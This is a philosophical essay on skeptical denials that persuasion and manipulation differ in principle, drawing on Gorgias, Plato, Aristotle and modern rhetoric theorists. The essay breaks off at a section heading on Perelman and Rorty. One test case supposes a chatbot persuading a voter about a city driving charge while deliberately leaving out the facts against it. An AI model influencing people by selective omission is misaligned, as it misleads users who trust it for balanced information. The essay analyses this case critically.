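# Skeptical denials of a principled line between persuasion and manipulation

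## What a line between persuasion and manipulation would have to do

Persuasion and manipulation are both ways of changing what other people think or do. Most people take them to differ in kind. Laying out the case for a job to a friend is persuasion, while sulking until he agrees to take it is manipulation. The difference matters in medicine, where ethicists widely hold that manipulation undermines a patient's consent, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018). Philosophers and lawyers have raised the same worry about advertising, politics and online services. A minority denies that any principled line separates the two. It includes Greek sophists (travelling teachers of public speaking in the fifth century BC), modern scholars of rhetoric, psychologists and a number of present-day philosophers, though they do not all deny the same thing.

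### Persuasion and rational persuasion

The usual definition of persuasion comes from communication research. O'Keefe's textbook *Persuasion* (2016) lists five features that clear cases share. First, the attempt succeeds; nobody says "I persuaded him but failed". Second, the persuader intends the change. Third, the other person has some freedom, so a robber who knocks a man out and takes his wallet has not persuaded him. Fourth, the influence works through communication, which is why talking someone into jumping off a roof might count and throwing him off does not. Fifth, the change is in a state of mind, usually an attitude (a general evaluation of a person, product or policy), even when the persuader ultimately wants a vote or a sale.

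O'Keefe combines these features into something like a definition but does not treat it as a sharp boundary. He thinks most concepts have fuzzy edges. A chair is furniture and a pencil is not, but people can argue about a television set. Worthington's *What is Persuasion?* gives another borderline case, in which a student gets her roommate's textbook by threatening to evict her. The case is borderline because the roommate chose to hand over the book, but hardly freely.

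Manipulation is in the same grey area, and O'Keefe doesn't decide whether it counts as persuasion. If the definition of persuasion requires good faith, it excludes some advertising, and critics will call it too narrow. If it doesn't, other critics will object that it includes sheer manipulation. McKenna (2025), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Persuasion*, adopts O'Keefe's definition but reads it more strictly, arguing that a manipulator circumvents the target's freedom, much as a coercer does, and so does not persuade at all. That seems too quick, because the target of a guilt trip can usually still say no and so seems to keep some freedom.

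Taken broadly, then, persuasion may well include some manipulation, and the contrast that most people have in mind is with *rational* persuasion. Mitchell and Douglas (2024), writing in the journal *Philosophy and Technology*, give four conditions for it:

1. The speaker brings it about that the listener adopts some attitude.
2. The speaker does so only by giving the listener reasons for adopting it.
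3. The listener adopts the attitude because he recognises at least some of those reasons.
4. The speaker intends all of this.

The second condition is the most important. A "reason" here is a fact that counts in favour of the attitude, so a lie cannot be one. Bribes and threats do not qualify either, because they create a new reason to comply instead of pointing to one that already exists. The third condition rules out accidental successes. Suppose a caller argues that a woman should replace her phone because it is insecure. She does not care about security, but she has to strain to hear him, and decides for that reason that she needs a better phone. His talking led her to change her mind sensibly, but he did not rationally persuade her.

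Mitchell and Douglas claim only that the four conditions are jointly sufficient, leaving open whether some rational persuasion fails to meet them. McKenna offers a possible example: a film that shows the inside of a factory farm with almost no commentary, and in which nobody states a reason. The film seems to give viewers reasons to think factory farming wrong, and a viewer who changes her mind because of what she saw may be responding as rationally as one who followed an explicit argument. McKenna concludes that whether the listener's change of mind was rational is a separate question from how the persuader brought it about.

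### Manipulation, between reasons and force

Coercion is at the opposite end of the spectrum from rational persuasion. Kiener defines it in *Coercion* as the use of force or threats to control what a person does. A jailer uses force when he moves or confines a prisoner. A robber who says "your money or your life" uses a threat, so the victim has to hand over the money to avoid being killed.

Manipulation is usually defined as any influence that is neither persuasion nor coercion. Blumenthal-Barby (2012), in *Between Reason and Coercion*, traces this three-way scheme in medical ethics to a 1986 book on informed consent by Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, and objects that it makes manipulation far too broad. A professor who offers extra credit for attending a lecture would count as manipulating her students, and so would a husband who compliments his wife to cheer her up after a hard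 day. Blumenthal-Barby would drop the word and speak of "nonargumentative influence", which either bypasses a person's reasoning, as a default setting does, or works against it, as social pressure often does. This concedes little to the sceptic, because she still distinguishes argument from every other kind of influence.

The word "manipulation" also covers acts that hardly compete with persuasion. In *Manipulation in Politics*, Noggle (2021) retells the philosopher Joel Rudinow's story about a man, Smith, whom a psychiatric clinic has refused to admit. Smith tells the admitting officer that he will climb a water tower and make a scene, does so, and comes back with policemen who ask the clinic to take him. He has misled the police about his state of mind, but he has influenced the admitting officer by changing the situation until admitting him is the only workable choice. Politicians who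 redraw electoral districts to suit themselves also act by changing the situation. The dispute over persuasion concerns what Smith did to the police, where one person changes another's mind.

Philosophers have proposed three main ideas about what manipulative ways of changing minds have in common. The first is that manipulation bypasses reason. This fits subliminal advertising as popularly imagined, where a hidden message makes people buy a drink without thinking. It does not fit a guilt trip, whose target thinks hard about what to do and generally knows what is going on. The second is that manipulation is trickery, meaning that it gets someone to adopt a faulty belief, emotion or other state of mind. The standard example is Iago, who feeds Othello false suspicions until Othello kills his wife. But a teenager who nags for a new phone need not trick anybody. The third is that manipulation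 is pressure that stops short of coercion. This fits peer pressure well but not Iago, who can ruin Othello without making any option more unpleasant to refuse.

The obvious repairs create new problems. If "bypassing reason" means any non-rational influence (influence through something that is not itself a reason for the conclusion), it may cover guilt trips, but it also covers wearing a good suit to a job interview, since one smart outfit tells the employer almost nothing about how the applicant normally dresses. Defining manipulation as "trickery or pressure" covers more of the clear cases but doesn't explain why such different things should share a name. Later theories, including Noggle's proposal that all manipulation works by inducing a mistake, try to explain this.

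### What would make the line principled

A line between persuasion and manipulation is principled if it rests on some feature of the influence and an observer can apply it without first deciding whether she approves of the speaker or the goal. A rough test is to keep the method the same and change the cause. Suppose two rival candidates hire the same consultant, who teaches both campaigns to make voters fear that their neighbours will despise them for voting the wrong way. A principled line classifies both campaigns the same way, so an observer who calls only the one she dislikes manipulative is not applying such a line.

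It follows that manipulation, so understood, can sometimes be right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a hypothetical interrogator who plays on a captured terrorist's feelings to learn where she has hidden a bomb. Most people would want him to do it but would still say he manipulated her. The entry therefore separates the question of how to identify manipulation from that of when and why it is wrong.

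The separation is less clean than it looks, though. According to the same entry, making someone feel guilty may not be manipulative if what she plans to do is seriously immoral, so classifying a guilt trip requires judging whether the guilt is deserved. This need not defeat the line, because whether guilt fits a deed is a different question from whether one likes the person who points it out. But in politics people disagree about what deserves guilt or fear, and a sceptic can fairly ask how often their answers to the two questions differ there.

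Three questions tend to run together in this debate, and a sceptic may answer no to any of them.

*Is there a difference?* To deny this is to hold that whatever makes manipulation work is also present in the persuasion that everyone accepts.

*Is the difference sharp?* O'Keefe's television set illustrates that there can be clear cases, like chairs and pencils, on either side of a grey area. The grey area still matters to anyone who has to write a rule and apply it to the cases in the middle.

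*Can we state the difference without making a moral judgment?* "Murder" means wrongful killing, so we have to decide whether a killing was wrong before we can call it murder. If "manipulation" means wrongful influence, its definition is also "moralized", as philosophers put it, and it is circular to say that an advertisement is wrong because it is manipulative. The philosopher Allen Wood wants such words to describe nonmoral facts, which can then be reasons for condemning something. Marcia Baron, on Noggle's account, takes the opposite approach and starts from the word's negative connotation, which she thinks any good theory has to explain.

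The literature on coercion shows that these questions are independent. Kiener reports that some theorists build wrongfulness into the definition of coercion so that "sleep with me or I will fire you" counts as coercion and "do your job or I will fire you" does not. Their opponents answer that a police officer who rightly says "drop the gun or I will shoot" coerces as surely as a robber does. Both sides accept that coercion exists and that it differs from persuasion.

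Most sceptics dispute that persuasion differs from manipulation at all. Gorgias, a Greek orator of the fifth century BC, compared the effect of speech on the soul to the effect of drugs on the body. Some rhetoricians go further and hold that persuasion settles what counts as true, so nobody can judge from outside it which appeals are honest. The ubiquity objection is that all persuasion includes non-rational influence, so no line through it is possible. A newer argument starts from the theory that human reasoning evolved for persuading others. If so, giving reasons may be just another technique for influencing an audience. Other sceptics accept the difference but deny that it is sharp or neutral. They hold that "manipulation" is a cluster concept, applied on the basis of several features, none of which is necessary, or that it does little more than express moral disapproval. Critics of research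 on propaganda and misinformation see such words as political labels for the other side's persuasion. Some writers on artificial intelligence think the categories fail for machines because the categories presuppose a speaker with intentions.

### Two test cases

Two examples are useful for trying out these claims, because neither contains a lie or a threat.

In the first, a surgeon believes an operation is best for her patient. She can tell him that 90% of patients survive it or that 10% die. She chooses "90% survive" because she expects that wording to win his consent, and some evidence suggests she is right to expect it.

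The surgeon has exerted no pressure and has stated a true, relevant fact. Yet if the patient would have refused on hearing "10% die", her wording helped to move him, and it is doubtful that she influenced him *only* by giving reasons. Her defenders point out that she has to put it one way or the other, and that even if she gives both figures, one must come first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies by describing a man on a packed subway train who cannot help bumping into people, and who uses the occasion to bump a rival for a job out of the door. The deliberate shove is not excused just because some jostling is unavoidable. This example counters the claim that unavoidable influence is always innocent, but it does not show that the surgeon's choice of words resembles the shove. Blumenthal-Barby, who discusses the same case, classes such wording as influence that bypasses reasoning,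 but thinks this leaves open whether it is permissible. She would ask whether the patient is aware of the influence, how he would feel about it, and what he may reasonably expect of a doctor.

In the second case, a chatbot argues to a voter that drivers should be charged for entering the city centre. Everything it tells him is true and relevant, but it leaves out facts that count against the charge because they would weaken its case.

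This looks like rational persuasion, since the voter recognises the reasons he is given and changes his mind because of them. McKenna, however, describes a historian who picks only the flattering facts about a favourite figure, and says the historian may be engaged in rational persuasion but is still clearly being manipulative. Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, calls a closely related practice "rational manipulation". A persuader does this when she argues for something she sincerely believes and knows a fact that the listener might take as important evidence against it, but withholds that fact because she fears it will mislead him. The listener must also have no compelling reason to expect her to withhold it.

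Breakey allows exceptions. A speaker who is short of time may keep to her strongest points, and politicians and salespeople may be one-sided because people expect it and can look elsewhere for the rest. The exception for time hardly applies to a chatbot that will talk for as long as the voter likes. The voter's expectations matter more. He should know that a chatbot on a campaign's own website is an advocate, but he has no such warning from a general assistant that he uses to look things up. Breakey's conditions also require a persuader who believes, knows and fears certain things, and whether a chatbot does any of these is disputed. One could instead ask whether the people who set it up meet the conditions.

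The chatbot case is hard to fit into the three-way scheme. If manipulation by definition excludes rational persuasion, the chatbot cannot be doing both, so either the four conditions are too generous or Breakey and McKenna have misused the word "manipulation". *Toxic Online Environments are what Makes Rational Persuasion Become Wrongful* (2024), a reply to Mitchell and Douglas, gives reason to suspect that the conditions are too generous. It describes a person faced with two camps that disagree about healthy eating, each with scientific arguments he cannot weigh against the other's. Which camp reaches him first may decide what he eats for years, yet by the four conditions that camp has still rationally persuaded him.

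The surgeon and the chatbot also influence people in different ways. The surgeon withholds nothing, since anyone who hears that 90% survive can work out how many die, so her influence comes from her wording. The chatbot may use neutral wording and still influence the voter by leaving information out. A test based only on loaded wording would therefore miss the chatbot's influence, and one based only on missing information would miss the surgeon's.

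## Gorgias and the claim that speech works like a drug

Gorgias came from Leontini, a Greek city in Sicily. He was born about 485 BC and lived to a great age (109, by some ancient reports). He visited Athens as an ambassador in 427, amazed the Athenians with his speaking, and for decades afterwards earned his living as a travelling orator, as Shaw recounts in *Gorgias of Leontini and Plato's Gorgias* (2024). One of his surviving speeches argues that Helen did nothing wrong. Greek poets blamed her for the Trojan War because she left her husband, the king of Sparta, and sailed to Troy with the Trojan prince Paris. The comparison of speech with drugs is in sections 8 to 14 of the 21 short sections in George Kennedy's English version, *Gorgias' Encomium of Helen* (1972).

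### Four excuses for Helen

Gorgias considers four possible causes of Helen's leaving and says that each would excuse her.

*The gods.* If Fate or a god sent her to Troy, she could not have prevented it, because the weaker cannot hinder the stronger.

*Force.* If Paris carried her off, he did the wrong and she suffered it. People should pity her and hate him.

Gorgias argues that if Paris talked Helen into leaving, she could no more resist his words than she could resist being dragged away, because speech is "a powerful lord".

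Gorgias argues that Helen is blameless if love made her go with Paris. He says that what we see leaves an imprint on the soul whether we like it or not, which is why soldiers sometimes flee at the mere sight of an enemy in armour. If the sight of Paris filled Helen with desire, then love is either a god, whom she could not resist, or a human disease, which nobody deserves blame for catching.

Engler (2025), in *Helen's argumentative coherence and the didactic element of Gorgias' rhetoric*, thinks the order is deliberate. The cases of the gods and of force rest on the principle that people are not responsible for what they do under coercion. Gorgias never states this principle, but most of his audience would have accepted it. Once his listeners have applied it to these two easy cases, he asks them to apply it to speech and love.

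Gorgias's claim about speech was bold, because Greeks normally treated persuasion and force as opposites. Engler mentions a story in Herodotus in which the Athenian commander Themistocles told the islanders of Andros that he had brought two gods, Persuasion and Necessity, meaning that they could either agree to what Athens wanted or be made to do it. Gorgias in effect denies that these were two different options.

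### How speech acts on the soul

Gorgias begins with effects his audience knew well. Poetry, which he defines as speech with metre, makes people shudder and weep over the misfortunes of strangers. Incantations bring pleasure and drive away pain. Neither has to give the listener a reason to believe anything, and Gorgias goes on to treat argument as working in the same way.

He then argues that speech would not have such power over listeners if they remembered all of the past, understood the present and foresaw the future. But on most subjects most people have only opinion to go by, and opinion is unreliable. Barnes (2022), in *Gorgias on Speech and the Soul*, compares opinion to a sense organ, since words reach the soul through opinion as visible things reach it through the eyes. Things look the way they do regardless of our wishes, but a skilled speaker can make even the incredible appear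 to what Gorgias calls "the eyes of opinion".

Gorgias gives three examples of the power of speech. Astronomers replace one opinion with another about things that nobody can see clearly. In the law courts, a speech wins over a crowd because it is skilfully written, whether or not it is true. Philosophers show in their debates how quickly a clever argument can change a belief. By including astronomers and philosophers, Gorgias puts the people with the best claim to be reasoning in the same class as enchanters.

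Futter (2011), in *Gorgias and the Psychology of Persuasion*, suggests that Gorgias saw even logical force as a kind of aesthetic effect. Suppose someone hears that Brutus was taller than Julius and that Julius was taller than Anthony. On this view, she believes that Brutus was taller than Anthony because the conclusion seems to fit, much as a word fits the metre of a poem. Futter admits that Gorgias never discusses the matter explicitly. If Futter is right, Gorgias held an early version of the ubiquity objection.

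Last, Gorgias compares speech to drugs. He says different drugs draw different fluids out of the body, and some cure disease while others kill. In the same way, some speeches cause grief, others pleasure, fear or courage, and some bewitch the soul "with a kind of evil persuasion". Gorgias may have meant this almost literally. He says speech has a tiny, invisible body, and Engler takes him to mean that words are material things that rearrange the soul.

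The whole argument can be set out as follows:

1. Nobody is to blame for what she is compelled to do.
2. On most subjects most people have opinion, not knowledge.
3. Speech acts on people who have only opinion as drugs act on the body.
4. Speech that acts on people in this way compels them.
5. So if speech persuaded Helen to leave, the speaker is to blame and she is not.

The Greek is damaged in the sentence where Gorgias states the fourth step. In Kennedy's version, persuasion has the form of necessity but *not* the same power. In *Greek and Roman Aesthetics*, Bychkov and Sheppard instead give persuasion "exactly the same power" as constraint, though it differs in essence. Another translation, *Gorgias' Helen*, leaves gaps where words are missing. All the translators whom Engler quotes agree with Bychkov and Sheppard, and the argument requires their reading. Gorgias goes straight on to say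 that speech constrains the soul and that a persuader does wrong just as someone who uses force does, and neither claim would follow if persuasion were weaker than constraint.

### Does it follow that persuasion is compulsion?

Even if speech sometimes overpowers people, it doesn't follow that persuasion as such is compulsion. The drug comparison doesn't show that it is, because although a large enough dose of a sedative will put anyone to sleep, many drugs work on one patient and not on another. Gorgias says only that *some* speeches bewitch.

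Gorgias's wording also makes his conclusion look stronger than it is. He says that speech compels the soul "which it persuaded". But "persuade" implies success, as in O'Keefe's first condition, so everyone whom a speaker has persuaded has by definition come to agree with him. That doesn't show that they had to agree, just as accepting an invitation doesn't show that someone couldn't have declined it. Gorgias needed to show that Helen could not have listened to Paris and stayed at home, and he gives no argument for that.

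Futter also distinguishes persuading someone *that* something is so from persuading her *to do* something. People can usually choose their actions but not their beliefs. Someone who looks out at the rain, for example, cannot decide to think it is dry. So speech, like sight, can in a sense compel belief. But in Plato's *Philebus*, a character remembers Gorgias often saying that persuasion makes everything its slave willingly and not by force. Futter reconciles this with the *Helen* by suggesting that the belief is compelled and the action that follows is voluntary.

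But if so, Helen went to Troy because she wanted to, and compulsion cannot excuse what the poets blamed her for. Engler cites a suggestion that Aristotle was answering the *Helen* when he called it ridiculous to say that anger or desire coerces us, since such feelings are part of human nature. Helen might have another excuse if Paris lied to her about what was waiting in Troy, but not if everything he told her was true. The best defence of Helen therefore relies on a difference between honest and dishonest persuasion.

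Gorgias himself points out another way speech differs from a drug. Knowing about a poison doesn't protect someone who takes it, but by his account speech would lose much of its power over people who knew the facts. In this respect speech is more like a placebo than a poison. Shaw illustrates this with the Athenian debate about invading Sicily, in which Alcibiades urged the expedition and Nicias advised caution. The Athenians followed Alcibiades and suffered a terrible defeat, but his speech could not have moved them if they had known how the expedition would end.

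A sceptic can reply that nobody knew how the expedition would end, and that people are nearly always in that position. That is fair, but listeners who lack knowledge can still ask questions, hear the other side and wait. Gorgias evidently knew this. In his *Defence of Palamedes*, a Greek hero whom Odysseus has falsely accused of treason asks the jurors to take their time. His request would be pointless if the accuser's speech had already compelled them. Admittedly, as Shaw notes, the audience knew that the jury in the legend convicted him.

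The argument also proves too much. If persuasion is compulsion, the Athenians who voted for the invasion were not responsible for it, and Paris would not be responsible for taking Helen if someone had talked him into it. A doctor would also wrong a patient by persuading him to take medicine. Engler asks whether Gorgias wrongs his own audience in the same way by persuading them.

The more modest claim that a sound argument and a spellbinding rhythm both act causally on the listener's mind is still true, but they are different kinds of cause. The argument about Brutus convinces a careful listener because its conclusion follows from its premises, and it stops convincing her if one changes a premise so that the conclusion no longer follows. A pleasing rhythm works equally well whether the statement is true or false. Futter allows for "logical illusions", in which a conclusion seems to follow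 but does not. But calling these illusions contrasts them with arguments whose conclusions do follow.

### A plaything that opens by praising truth

Scholars disagree about how seriously to take the *Helen*. Gorgias ends it by calling it his "plaything", or "diversion" in Kennedy's translation. Clever speeches on unpromising subjects were a recognised genre, and Barnes lists praises of salt, mice and pebbles. Isocrates, in his own *Helen* (translated by George Norlin, 1928), mocks people who choose an absurd subject and then congratulate themselves on handling it tolerably. Barnes thinks that Gorgias used jokes to raise serious questions without trying to settle them. Engler reads him as a teacher showing an audience how to move from one opinion to its opposite. Shaw declines to say whether Gorgias believed any of it.

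Whether Gorgias was joking matters less than one might expect, because an argument can be good even if its author didn't mean it seriously. The speech is also a small test of its own thesis about the power of speech, which gains some support when people come away convinced that Helen was innocent and loses some when they are entertained but unconvinced.

A harder question is whether Gorgias already assumes the line that a sceptic would use him to deny. He opens by listing what is becoming to various things: beauty to a body, wisdom to a soul, truth to a speech. He promises to prove the truth about Helen, says that speech may have "deceived" her, and calls one kind of persuasion evil. All this implies that we can judge a speech by something other than whether it works. (The rhetoricians who think that persuasion settles what is true deny even that.)

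Kennedy's translation of a sentence in section 11 counts against this, because it reads as a claim that everyone who persuades does so with a false argument. If so, no persuasion is honest, so manipulation can't be distinguished from honest persuasion, and Gorgias's own speech is false if it succeeds. Bychkov and Sheppard translate the sentence as an exclamation about how *many* people have persuaded others with falsehoods, which allows that some persuaders are honest.

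Their version fits better with the praise of truth. On this reading, Gorgias accepts that true and false speeches differ and denies only that they differ in power. A listener who has only opinion to go on is moved equally by both. This is more troubling than the claim about compulsion, because it means that the line between persuasion and manipulation might exist and still be of no use to the person who most needs it.

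### Plato on teaching, flattery and knowledge

In Plato's *Gorgias*, the character Gorgias boasts that rhetoric will make the doctor your slave, and that he has persuaded patients whom his brother, a doctor, could not. Barney, in *Gorgias' Defense*, calls this a manipulative conception of rhetoric. She finds that Gorgias also slips into a cooperative one, in which the orator is an expert on justice who serves the community, and that he never chooses between them.

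Socrates first replies (454–455) by separating teaching, which is persuasion that produces knowledge, from persuasion that produces belief without knowledge. He argues that belief differs from knowledge because beliefs can be false and knowledge cannot, yet someone who has learned a thing and someone who merely believes it have both been persuaded. Gorgias concedes that orators produce only belief. Socrates adds that nobody could teach a large crowd about important matters in a short time.

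Socrates' test draws a principled line, since one can apply it without liking or disliking the speaker's cause. But that line does not separate persuasion from manipulation. Nicias gave the Athenians honest advice about Sicily, but the test groups him with demagogues because he could not give his audience knowledge of the future.

Socrates then calls rhetoric a form of flattery (463–465). A doctor aims at health and can explain his prescriptions. A pastry cook aims only at pleasure but claims to know which foods are best, and if the two competed before a jury of children, the doctor would starve. Rhetoric, Socrates says, stands to justice as pastry-cooking stands to medicine. Orators give no thought to what is best for their listeners, and they rely on a mere knack that they cannot explain. Gorgias had stressed the power of speech as a drug, but Socrates asks whether the speaker knows or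 cares what it will do to the listener.

Flattery is too narrow a test for manipulation. Gorgias had already mentioned speeches that frighten people, and a campaign that makes voters dread their neighbours' contempt does not flatter them. The test also misses a doctor who lies to a patient for the sake of the patient's health, because the doctor is thinking of what is best. And if we have to decide what really is best for the listener, we are judging the speaker's goal, which a principled line was supposed to let us avoid.

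In a later dialogue, the *Phaedrus*, Plato is kinder to rhetoric and adopts much of the comparison with medicine. A man who knows which drugs cause vomiting, but not whom to give them to, when, or how much, is not a doctor. Similarly, someone who has learned a set of verbal tricks has not mastered the art of speaking. To master it, he must know what kinds of soul there are, which speeches suit which souls, and the truth about his subject.

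Plato supports this last requirement by having Socrates argue that even a deceiver needs to know the truth. To lead someone by small steps from one thing to its opposite without getting confused himself, the deceiver has to know exactly how things resemble and differ. So the knowledge that makes a speaker skilful does not make him honest. Someone who knew the truth and could fit his words to each listener might be an excellent teacher or a very dangerous manipulator. Socrates hopes that a wise person would go to such trouble to please the gods rather than other people, but that depends on the speaker's character.

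### Aristotle on jurors and sophists

Aristotle, Plato's student, opens his *Rhetoric* by complaining that earlier handbooks dealt mostly with stirring up pity, anger and similar feelings, which have nothing to do with the facts of a case. He says that working on a juror in this way is like bending a ruler before measuring with it. On this view, the speaker's fault is that he tampers with the juror's judgment instead of showing him something about the case. Prosecution and defence can both do this, and Gorgias arguably does it himself. Futter suggests that Gorgias's listeners see Helen as a victim because they already pity her, although they think they pity her because they see her as a victim.

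The comparison to a bent ruler fits the two test cases less well. The surgeon who says "90% survive" may be distorting her patient's judgment, but it is hard to say which wording would avoid this. The chatbot that omits the facts against a driving charge presents only some of the relevant facts, but it does not distort the judgment applied to them.

Aristotle also seems to teach what he condemns. He lists emotion as one of three means of persuasion, along with argument and the speaker's character, and devotes much of his second book to how to arouse it. One way to reconcile his teaching with his condemnation is to say that pity for someone who has suffered undeserved harm is a correct response to the facts, so only misplaced pity distorts judgment. We then have to decide who deserves pity, just as we had to decide whether guilt was deserved before calling a guilt trip manipulative.

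Later in the same chapter, Aristotle says that the same skill lets a person recognise both what is persuasive and what only seems so. He holds that choice, not ability, makes someone a sophist. Rhetoric can do great harm when misused, he argues, but so can strength, health, wealth and military command. In Plato's dialogue, the character Gorgias had defended rhetoric in a similar way, saying that nobody should blame a boxing teacher if a pupil hits his father. Barney thinks that Aristotle deliberately misreads Plato here, since Plato objected that rhetoric is deceptive by nature, not merely open to abuse.

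Aristotle's position partly supports the sceptic, because if honest speakers and sophists have the same skill, we cannot tell them apart by what they are able to do. It still allows a line between persuasion and manipulation, based on whether a speaker knowingly passes off a bad argument as a good one, whichever side he is on. The listener may be unable to tell whether he is doing this. Aristotle was not very worried about that, because he thought that people have a good enough natural sense of the truth and usually reach it, and that true and just causes tend to win unless their advocates argue badly. This view is close to the opposite of Gorgias's premise that opinion is slippery, and evidence about how easily people are misled bears on which of them was right.

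## The view that truth itself is settled by persuasion

Aristotle could be relaxed about clever speakers because he thought there was a truth to be found before anyone argued about it. In the second half of the twentieth century, some American scholars of rhetoric came to doubt this and held that people make truth, or at least what passes for truth, by persuading one another. By "rhetoric" they meant persuasive language in general, and their slogan was that rhetoric is "epistemic", meaning that it produces knowledge.

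If they are right, the line between persuasion and manipulation is in trouble. Mitchell and Douglas count only facts as reasons, so anyone who applies their definition of rational persuasion has to know what the facts are. The denial has three steps:

1. To call a piece of persuasion manipulative is to fault it by some standard, for instance because it was false, irrelevant or missing important evidence.
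2. What a community counts as true, relevant or important is itself the product of earlier persuasion.
3. So the critic has no neutral standard and is only measuring one piece of persuasion against the results of another.

Gorgias thought that a good speaker could make the false look true. On this view, a speaker who convinces everybody has made it true.

### Scott's argument from uncertainty

Robert L. Scott's "On Viewing Rhetoric as Epistemic" (1967) started the discussion. Scott objected to an old division of labour in which experts find the truth and orators then make it attractive to everyone else. That division makes sense only if someone can know the truth before the persuasion starts, and Scott argued that nobody does on practical questions.

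*On Viewing Rhetoric as Epistemic* relies on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's distinction between "analytic" and "substantial" arguments, according to RhetorClick's entry on the paper. In one of Toulmin's examples, slightly simplified, a speaker reasons that all of Jack's sisters have red hair and Anne is one of his sisters, so Anne has red hair. If the speaker is looking at all the sisters as he says this, the argument is analytic. Its conclusion is certain, but he learns nothing because he can already see Anne's hair. If he last saw the sisters three years ago, the argument does tell him something about Anne today, but she may have dyed her hair. The argument is then substantial, because its conclusion goes beyond the evidence.

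So no argument can both give certainty and inform us about a changing world. People still have to act, and Scott thought they deal with their conflicting claims through "cooperative critical inquiry", a phrase he took from the debate theorists Douglas Ehninger and Wayne Brockriede. He concluded that truth is "something to be created moment by moment". The quotation comes from Behr's essay *Communicating Christ to the Postmodern World*, which opposes Scott from a Christian standpoint but reports his views in some detail.

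Scott did not mean to excuse manipulation. He thought people who face up to uncertainty owe each other tolerance, since nobody's claim is certain, and must take responsibility for what they do. Someone who is sure of the truth can treat herself as its instrument and blame the truth for the consequences.

It doesn't follow from "nobody is certain" that "people create the truth". Jurors may be unable to be certain who stole a car, but their verdict doesn't make the defendant a thief. Anne may have dyed her hair, but that doesn't mean an argument decides its colour. Harpine, in *Analyzing How Rhetoric is Epistemic*, finds a related confusion throughout this literature between two senses of "certain". The word can describe a fact, as in "it is certain that I will have to pay taxes", or a feeling, as in "I feel certain that I will". Persuasion obviously produces the feeling, but that doesn't show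 that it produces the fact. Harpine suggests that these theorists should stop talking about certainty altogether.

Scott himself was fairly cautious. In 1976 he wrote that rhetoric aims at knowledge that is "social and ethical", and described people comparing their individual views until they reach something close to certainty. According to *Rhetoric and Power*, he later questioned his choice of the word "epistemic".

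### Brummett, Fish and Nietzsche

Barry Brummett went further in a 1976 article on "intersubjectivity", the idea that reality is something people share. He argued that people never encounter a reality without meaning, and that they get their meanings from one another. On this view, agreement makes things real for human purposes, rather than just helping people find out what is real.

In a later talk, *Partisan Epistemology and Transparent Tropes in Contemporary Discourse*, Brummett (1993) says that a handbook of persuasion records what counts as knowledge in a culture, because it lists what people will accept. Older handbooks offered arguments that either side could use. Brummett thinks that Americans no longer share one set of standards, so each side now defends its own way of knowing against the other's. His examples include the fast cutting of music videos, which favours quick impressions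 over sustained argument, and news coverage that treats politics as a contest in handling controversy. If the two sides don't agree on what counts as support for a claim, each can call the other's methods manipulative, and they have no shared rule for settling the dispute.

But "what counts as knowledge" may mean only what people accept, and everyone agrees that persuasion affects that. Brummett also complains that nobody knew what Lani Guinier thought while President Clinton's handling of her nomination was in the news. The complaint makes sense only if her ideas differed from the impression the coverage gave.

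Stanley Fish, a literary and legal theorist, makes the case with more care in his essay "Rhetoric". He borrows a contrast between "serious man", who has a stable self and lives in a world that exists whatever he says about it, and "rhetorical man", a performer whose self and world take shape as he performs. Serious man sees rhetoric as a distraction. Fish sides with rhetorical man. He argues that anyone who dismisses a speech as "mere rhetoric" must claim to have the plain facts, and he thinks that getting people to see something as plain fact is the most successful form of rhetoric.

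The Philosophers' Magazine's *Snapshot Stanley Fish* explains that Fish thinks people have no deeper self beneath the commitments they pick up from families, professions and other institutions. This is a problem for anyone who says that manipulators bypass their target's *own* judgment, since other people put that judgment there. But that account can still hold, because a commitment learned from others is still the person's own. A woman who learned from her teachers to check sources now cares about checking them, and a speaker who hides his sources to stop her is working against a commitment she really has.

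Nietzsche influenced all of these writers. He taught a course on ancient rhetoric in the early 1870s and claimed that all language is rhetorical. To use the word "leaf", we ignore the differences between countless leaves. In an unpublished essay of 1873, he called truths metaphors that people have forgotten are metaphors. Even so, someone who uses the word "leaf" in its ordinary sense can be wrong about whether there is one on the table. Nietzsche's views are also hard to reconcile with the idea that language makes reality. The introduction to Antal's *Catching Fish With A Petard* points out that he would have denied that language comes first, and regarded it as preserving error.

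### The weak claim and the strong one

In its weak form, the slogan that rhetoric is epistemic means that people reach knowledge by arguing with one another. The strong form adds that there is nothing outside argument to check that knowledge against. Sonja Foss, whom Behr quotes, states the strong form when she says that reality is "whatever we describe it as".

The weak claim is surely right about much of science. In *What Is Scientific Truth and Why Does It Keep Changing*, Daston (2023) recalls how quickly expert advice changed during the Covid pandemic. She concludes that scientific knowledge is the most reliable kind we have, but not the eternal truth of philosophers or theologians. But the answers changed because of new observations, experiments and clinical trials. Scientists had to persuade one another about what the trials meant, but persuasion could not change the results. In *Facts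 truth and objectivity today*, Rosengren (2017), a professor of rhetoric, likewise holds that all knowledge is human and that we need not give up objectivity or truth because of this.

To deny a principled line between persuasion and manipulation, a skeptic needs the strong claim that persuasion settles truth itself. Suppose a company persuades every doctor that a drug is safe, using studies from which it removed the patients whose livers failed. If only the weak claim is true, the drug was dangerous all along and the company misled the doctors about it. On the strong claim, the drug was safe until someone persuaded the doctors otherwise. A defender may correctly reply that "liver failure" is also a description people have agreed on, but the patients fell ill before anyone agreed on how to describe their illness.

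The strong claim is more plausible about values. Whether it is fair to charge drivers for entering a city centre may well have no answer apart from what people can justify to each other. But the chatbot that argues for the charge in the earlier example can be criticised for leaving out facts, and whether it did so is a factual question. Someone who believes that persuasion settles every moral question can therefore still judge whether the chatbot hid evidence.

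The third step of the denial also doesn't follow from the second, because "neutral" can mean either "independent of all human agreement" or "the same for both sides". The offside rule in football is neutral only in the second sense. People made it up, argued about it and changed it several times, but a referee can apply it to both teams without preferring either. A principled line between persuasion and manipulation needs to be neutral only in this second sense. It could be entirely a human product and still prohibit the same tactics for rival campaigns.

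This leaves Brummett's worry that opposing camps follow different rules. Aikin (2008), in *Three Objections to the Epistemic Theory of Argument Rebutted*, thinks such worries are overstated. Philosophers disagree about *why* seeing a hand in front of your face gives you a reason to believe it is there, but hardly any deny that it does. The same goes for relying on memory, or on sources with a good record. These principles won't settle a dispute over fairness, and political camps often disagree about which sources have a good record. But the principles still give both camps a reason to object when someone forges a document.

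### Perelman's universal audience and Rorty's free discussion

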